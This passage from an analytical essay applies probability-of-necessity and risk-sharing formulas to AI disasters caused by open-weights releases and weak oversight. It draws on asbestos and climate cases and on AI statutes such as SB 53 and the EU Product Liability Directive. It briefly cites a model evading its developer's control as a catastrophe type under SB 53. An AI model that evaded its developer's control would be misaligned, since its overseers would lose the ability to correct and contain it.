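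share of the release = (p₁₁ + p₁₀ − p₀₁ − p₀₀)/(2 × p₁₁)

share of weak oversight = (p₁₁ + p₀₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₀)/(2 × p₁₁)

share of the background = p₀₀/p₁₁.

The formula averages the release's effect over the two possible orders of the causes. The release raises the risk by 1 point (from 1% to 2%) if it comes first and by 7 points (from 3% to 10%) if it comes after weak oversight, so the average is 4 points out of 10. Game theorists use the same kind of average, called the Shapley value, to divide the profits of a joint venture among partners.

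Luo and colleagues apply the formula to tobacco and asbestos. In a Norwegian study, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. These figures give a PN of 0.85 for smoking and 0.79 for asbestos. Under the equal-split rule, smoking's share is 51.77% and asbestos's is 45.57%, with 2.66% unexplained by either. The shares are nearly equal because at least two thirds of the cancers in workers with both exposures required both.

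For two equivalent releases, the rule gives each company 50%, although each release has a PN of 0. This equal split is a convention that no data could show to be correct, though many people will find it fairer than holding neither company responsible. Luo and colleagues tried three other rules on the same cancer figures.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between factors that mattered | 51.77% | 45.57% | 2.66% |
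| Larger share for the background | 32.55% | 30.07% | 37.38% |
| Weighted against smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2.39% |
| Weighted against asbestos | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2.39% |

The rule weighted against asbestos is meant for cases where an employer's negligence seems worse than a worker's smoking. It gives asbestos 20% of the responsibility even for cancers that smoking alone would have caused. Stating the result as a precise percentage of "causal responsibility" hides the fact that it rests on a judgement about blame.

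In the AI example, the choice of rule determines which factor gets the largest share. If weak oversight takes the place of asbestos in that last rule, it gets 59–60% and the release gets 31–32%. If the release takes that place instead, it gets 51–52% and weak oversight gets 39–40%. The choice matters less if one factor causes most of the harm on its own. When Luo and colleagues raised the risk from asbestos alone to an invented 4%, asbestos received the largest share under all four rules.

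The shares also depend on how finely we divide the factors. Suppose "weak oversight" consisted of poor monitoring and a slow response to alerts, and was dangerous only because both were present. If we extend the equal split to three factors, the release gets a third of the 6 disasters that needed every factor, and its total share falls from 40% to 30%, although its PN is still 0.7. A company would therefore have good reason to divide other parties' failings into as many factors as possible.

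Luo and colleagues leave three or more factors to later research because the number of response types grows quickly. Even if no factor ever prevents a disaster, there are 20 types with three factors and 168 with four. The data also become harder to find. Calculating the shares for two factors requires four risks, including the risk of disaster with a release under strong oversight and the risk with weak oversight but no release. For the seven conditions behind the Hugging Face intrusion, a full division would require 128 risks.

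### If one factor brings about the other

Luo and colleagues' method also assumes that neither factor affects the other. This is plausible for smoking and asbestos, but much less so for releasing a model's weights and weak oversight. A company cannot monitor or withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so the release causes much of the weak oversight.

Suppose that the company had strong oversight until it published the weights, and that publication ended this oversight. Without the release, oversight would have stayed strong and the risk would have been 1%, so the release has a PN of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 instead of 0.7. The 2% risk is for a release under strong oversight, which the company could not have brought about. Dividing responsibility into 40% for the release and 50% for weak oversight would let the company present half of the effect of its own decision as a separate problem.

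If there was a 50% chance that the company would have relaxed its oversight anyway, whatever kind of world it was in, the risk without the release is 2%, halfway between 3% and 1%. PN is then 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. An inquiry would need evidence about the company's plans to estimate how likely it was to relax its oversight anyway.

The influence can also run in the other direction. Weak oversight, including weak security, might let an employee leak the weights. Better oversight would then have prevented the publication too, so weak oversight is the cause with a PN of 0.9. Investigators therefore have to establish the order of events before they divide responsibility. If the same company was responsible for both the publication and the oversight, they may not need to divide it, because the PN of 0.9 for the two together is already the probability that the company's decisions were necessary for the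 disaster.

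## The probability of necessity in courts and AI statutes

A person who sues over an AI disaster will usually have to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the probability of necessity (PN) measures how likely it is that the test is met. In a civil case, the claimant must prove the point "on the balance of probabilities", or "more likely than not" in American terms. A PN above 0.5 therefore appears to meet this standard.

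In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), a UK Supreme Court case about asbestos, Lord Brown gives the example of a worker who loses a finger after his employer failed to provide protective gloves. The employer pays for the whole injury if there was a 60% chance that the worker would have worn them, and nothing if he probably would not have. Assuming that gloves would have saved the finger, PN is 0.6 in the first situation, but the court does not multiply the damages by 0.6, because the law treats whatever is more likely than not as proved. Lord Brown calls this rough justice. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment, accepts that some defendants will pay for harm they did not cause and others will not pay for harm they did.

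### The doubling-of-risk rule

A judge can ask the worker's colleagues whether he usually wore gloves. For a disease with several possible causes, there may be little evidence besides two rates. If there is no confounding, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, p1/p0. If RR is above 2, then 1/RR is below 1/2 and

PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR > 1/2.

This is the doubling-of-risk rule. An American court stated it in 1982 in *Cook v. United States*, a case about a nerve disorder that some people developed after swine flu vaccination. According to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list of such cases on a lawyer's blog, the court held that the plaintiff met the burden of proof if the risk was more than twice as high among vaccinated people. In 1997, in a case about a drug and birth defects, the Supreme Court of Texas saw a rational basis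 for the rule but refused to make it a "litmus test". Tian and Pearl call the rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not", since PN can be above 0.5 even if RR is below 2.

Stricter standards of proof require much higher ratios. ClientEarth's *Glossary of Key Terms*, written for climate lawyers, puts the criminal standard at 98% or 99% certainty. Rates alone would meet that standard only if the factor multiplied the risk by 50 or 100, respectively.

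Lord Phillips warns that a ratio just above 2 is a "tenuous" basis for a finding, because the margin is thin and the data may be unreliable. Suppose a study estimates a ratio of 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 3.5. The estimated lower limit on PN is then 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.71.

Even with perfect data, a small difference in risk can greatly change the result under the rule. Suppose 1,000 people are each harmed after the same kind of exposure, which never prevents the harm. If the risk ratio is 2.1, the exposure caused about 524 of the harms, and the defendant pays for all 1,000. If the ratio is 1.9, the exposure caused about 474, and the defendant pays for none.

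### Harm that would have come later anyway

In the second of those cases, the exposure may have made the harm happen sooner. The defendant escapes because a low ratio seems to show that the harm would probably have happened anyway, but *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* reports that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins therefore argue that a ratio below 2 does not show that causation is improbable. Their argument holds even if the exposure never prevents harm, so it is separate from the problem of monotonicity.

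*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem with two exposed people, A and B, and an unexposed twin for each. A dies during the study, and A's twin dies later in the study. B and B's twin both survive. Each group has one death by the end, so the risk ratio is 1 and the fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 0, although the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

Using death rates per year of observation helps only a little. In a 10-year study where A dies after 2 years and the twin after 8, the exposed pair has one death in 12 person-years and the unexposed pair has one in 18. The rate ratio is 1.5, which gives 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33, but the exposure still hastened 100% of the exposed deaths.

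Greenland (1999) says in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that experts equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation so often that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the risk ratio separately for different periods after the first exposure. This works if the harm clusters soon after exposure but fails if the hastening is spread evenly. The court in *Cook* did refer to cases with a particular delay after vaccination. Suppose that ten out of 100 worlds have a disaster if a company keeps its model's weights private, one in each year from year 2 to year 11. An open-weights release brings each disaster forward by one year, so they happen in years 1 to 10 instead. In each year from 2 to 10, there is one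 disaster with or without the release, so the ratio for that year is about 1, although the release hastened every disaster.

In AI cases, a release seems likely to have hastened the harm, since releases often make a capability available some months sooner. If a court counted even a day's difference in timing, almost anything that sped up an attack would be a cause of it.

### One claimant and a group's rate

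A more basic objection is that a rate describes a group, while a court has to decide what happened to one person. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Rodger discusses an earlier judge's hypothetical case. Of 100 men who work with brick dust, 30 will get a skin disease even if they can shower after work, and 70 will get it if they cannot. A man who could not shower gets the disease. The risk ratio is 2.33, and PN is at least 40/70 = 0.57.

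Lord Rodger replies that the man is either one of the 30 or one of the other 40, and that the statistics cannot show which. He accepts that the lack of a shower was more probably than not the cause, but not that this proves what actually happened. Unless a special rule applies, he wants some non-statistical evidence as well, such as an illness that began immediately after the patient took a drug. Lord Mance adds that the law "should not treat people and even companies as statistics". According to *Epidemiological evidence in law*, South Korea's Supreme Court similarly held that when a disease has many causes, a correlation with a risk factor does not necessarily show that the factor caused a particular person's illness.

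The usual example is a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one, where a taxi that nobody saw clearly knocks down a pedestrian. Few people would make the blue company pay just because 75% of the taxis are blue. Lord Phillips points out that the number of taxis is a poor measure of the risk, and that the companies' accident records and their care in choosing drivers would matter more. This is an objection to crude estimates of PN rather than to using PN. Better information about the case changes the estimate, as it did in Tian and Pearl's drug lawsuit example. Tortini similarly replies to Greenland that researchers can study the claimant's subgroup, and that the claimant must produce such evidence.

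Lady Hale agrees with Lord Rodger that doubling the risk is not a suitable test of causation, but she doubts that judges can ignore statistics. They already rely on "overall probabilities" when they decide which witness to believe, and these are often only hunches about human behaviour. She sees no reason to trust such hunches more than well-researched data.

The judges disagree more about how much evidence the law should require before it makes someone pay than about the arithmetic. PN does not settle this, because it doesn't measure how much evidence supports it. PN could be 0.57 whether it was calculated from two overall rates or from a thorough investigation, but a single new fact could easily overturn the estimate from the two rates.

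AI disasters would make this harder because there may be no similar past cases, so the rates would come from test environments or expert estimates. Lord Kerr warned in *Sienkiewicz* that epidemiological evidence built on assumptions can carry "a false air of authority", and a judge would probably be at least as cautious about a p0 taken from simulated hacking exercises. A court should find server records, or runs restarted just before the harmful act, more persuasive because they concern the event in dispute.

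### Full liability with a risk ratio of 1.18

Enid Costello worked from 1966 to 1984 at a factory that made steel drums. She spent most of her time in an office but sometimes walked through areas with asbestos dust, which her employer had wrongly failed to control. In 2006 she died of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in all or almost all cases. Everybody breathes in a little asbestos from the general air. The trial judge found that this background exposure gave her a risk of 24 in a million, and that the factory raised it to 28.39 in a million. So

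RR = 28.39/24 = 1.18

FAR = 1 − 24/28.39 = 0.15.

The judge applied the doubling-of-risk rule, concluded that the general air had caused the cancer and dismissed the claim. The rates don't establish this, because asbestos may act on several of the six or seven genetic changes that turn a healthy cell into a cancer. The factory's dust might therefore have brought forward a cancer that the general air would have caused later.

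The Supreme Court unanimously held the factory's owner, Greif, liable for the whole of the damage. It relied on a special rule that had developed in three steps:

- In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had each wrongly exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could show whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk.
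- In *Barker* (2006), the same court limited each employer's payment to its share of the total risk. On that basis, Greif would have owed about 15% of the damages.
- Parliament reversed this limit for mesothelioma later in 2006, so each liable employer now owes the full amount and can seek contributions from others.

The court rejected Greif's argument that the rule should not apply if there was only one wrongdoer and the other source was ordinary air. It also refused to define a "material" increase as a doubling, because that would bring back the test the rule was meant to replace. An increase is material unless it is too small to matter, which the trial judge decides on the facts. In a second appeal heard at the same time, the court upheld an award of £240,000 for a woman who was exposed to asbestos at her secondary school, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary.

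Lady Hale acknowledged that the rule makes defendants pay in full even if they probably did not cause the disease. The judges accepted this because medical science cannot identify which fibres caused the disease, and the but-for test would leave nearly all victims without compensation.

This special rule differs from an older one for harm that builds up gradually. In a 1956 case about lung disease from silica dust, the employer was responsible for only part of the dust, but that part had certainly made the disease worse. The claimant had to prove a material contribution to the harm, whereas the claimants in *Fairchild* and *Sienkiewicz* only had to prove a material contribution to the risk.

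| Legal test | What the claimant has to show | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Without the conduct, the harm would probably not have happened | PN above 0.5 |
| Material contribution to the harm | The conduct was part of what produced the harm | None; it requires evidence about the causal process |
| Material contribution to the risk | The conduct raised the risk by more than a trivial amount | p1 compared with p0, with no fixed threshold |

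For most other kinds of injury, English law still uses the but-for test. Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to proving but-for causation by showing a doubled risk in some other diseases, but Lord Rodger and Lady Hale objected, and none of these remarks was necessary for the decision. If criminals used one of two equivalent open-weights models in an attack and nobody could find out which, a victim who sued both developers would face much the same difficulty as the workers in *Fairchild*. The special rule would help that victim only if a court extended it to AI, and Lord Brown warned that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril".

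### A climate case in Germany

Several climate scholars have suggested that a FAR of 0.5 could be the liability threshold for extreme weather. A heat wave with a FAR of 0.75 would exceed that threshold, but the 0.75 compares the actual climate with one without any human emissions, whereas a lawsuit normally concerns one company's emissions.

The Peruvian farmer and mountain guide Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He lives below a glacial lake that could burst its banks, and he asked RWE to pay for flood protection in proportion to its share of historical industrial emissions, which was less than half a percent. He relied on research that attributed the glacier's retreat to human-caused warming.

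The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025. It held that a large emitter could in principle be liable for such dangers, even across borders. But after hearing experts, it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%, which it considered too low. It therefore did not have to decide how much RWE had contributed.

The case failed on p1, the size of the risk. Even if emissions had caused all of the danger (a FAR of 1), the risk would still have been only 1%. No flood had happened, so there was no PN to calculate. If there had been a flood and the court had applied the but-for test to RWE alone, PN would probably have been tiny, because the world's other emissions would have remained. The claimant avoided this problem by asking for a proportional share, much as the ruling in *Barker* did for asbestos before Parliament intervened.

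### What AI statutes ask for

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

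This wording does not require necessity. A model could materially contribute to a catastrophe that another model would have made possible anyway, in which case PN is 0. A low PN therefore would not rule out a material contribution, though a high PN would be good evidence of one. The law does not define "materially" as a percentage, so it is unclear whether a FAR of 0.15 would be enough.

SB 53 also sets part of the baseline. It excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a competitor's model that would have provided them. For such information, the law uses something close to a pre-AI baseline, so a series of small releases would not escape the law so easily.

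SB 53 fines developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish, report or follow a framework. It does not make them pay victims, who would have to sue under ordinary injury law. The probability of necessity would matter more in such a suit than in enforcing SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set a stricter causal test than California's law. It covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities also had to be a substantial factor in it, the person's action had to be foreseeable, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. Amendments in 2026 largely replaced these definitions with California's, which refer to the risk of a material contribution. Estimates of p1 and p0 before deployment would be useful under both laws, since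 both require developers to assess risks in advance.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, provides for compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exclusion may cover some open-weights releases. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

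Because the causal link must be between the defect and the damage, the baseline is the same product without the defect. Suppose the risk of some harm is 1% with a faulty safeguard, 0.4% with a working one and 0.1% without the product. If there is no confounding and the fault never prevents the harm, PN is 0.6 for the defect, but would be 0.9 for the product as a whole.

The directive requires a court to presume the causal link in two situations. The first is when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The second is when the victim faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, especially because of technical complexity, but shows that it is likely. The company can rebut either presumption. An attacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the company's liability to the victim.

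| Law | Causal wording | What PN or FAR could add |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Risk of a material contribution to a catastrophe | Estimates of the added risk before deployment; a high PN after an incident would support a report |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same | The same |
| Product Liability Directive | A causal link between defect and damage, which courts sometimes presume | Evidence that a link is likely, or evidence to rebut the presumption |

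The presumptions matter most when PN is uncertain. If a defect raises the risk of a rare harm by half, the risk ratio is 1.5, and without confounding PN is between 0.33 and 1. A victim who has to prove that PN is above 0.5 cannot do so from the rates of harm alone. But if the court presumes the causal link, the company cannot use those rates to show that PN is below 0.5. It would need a convincing argument that the defect never prevents such harm, which would make PN 0.33, or evidence about the particular case, such as records showing that the attackers had another way in.
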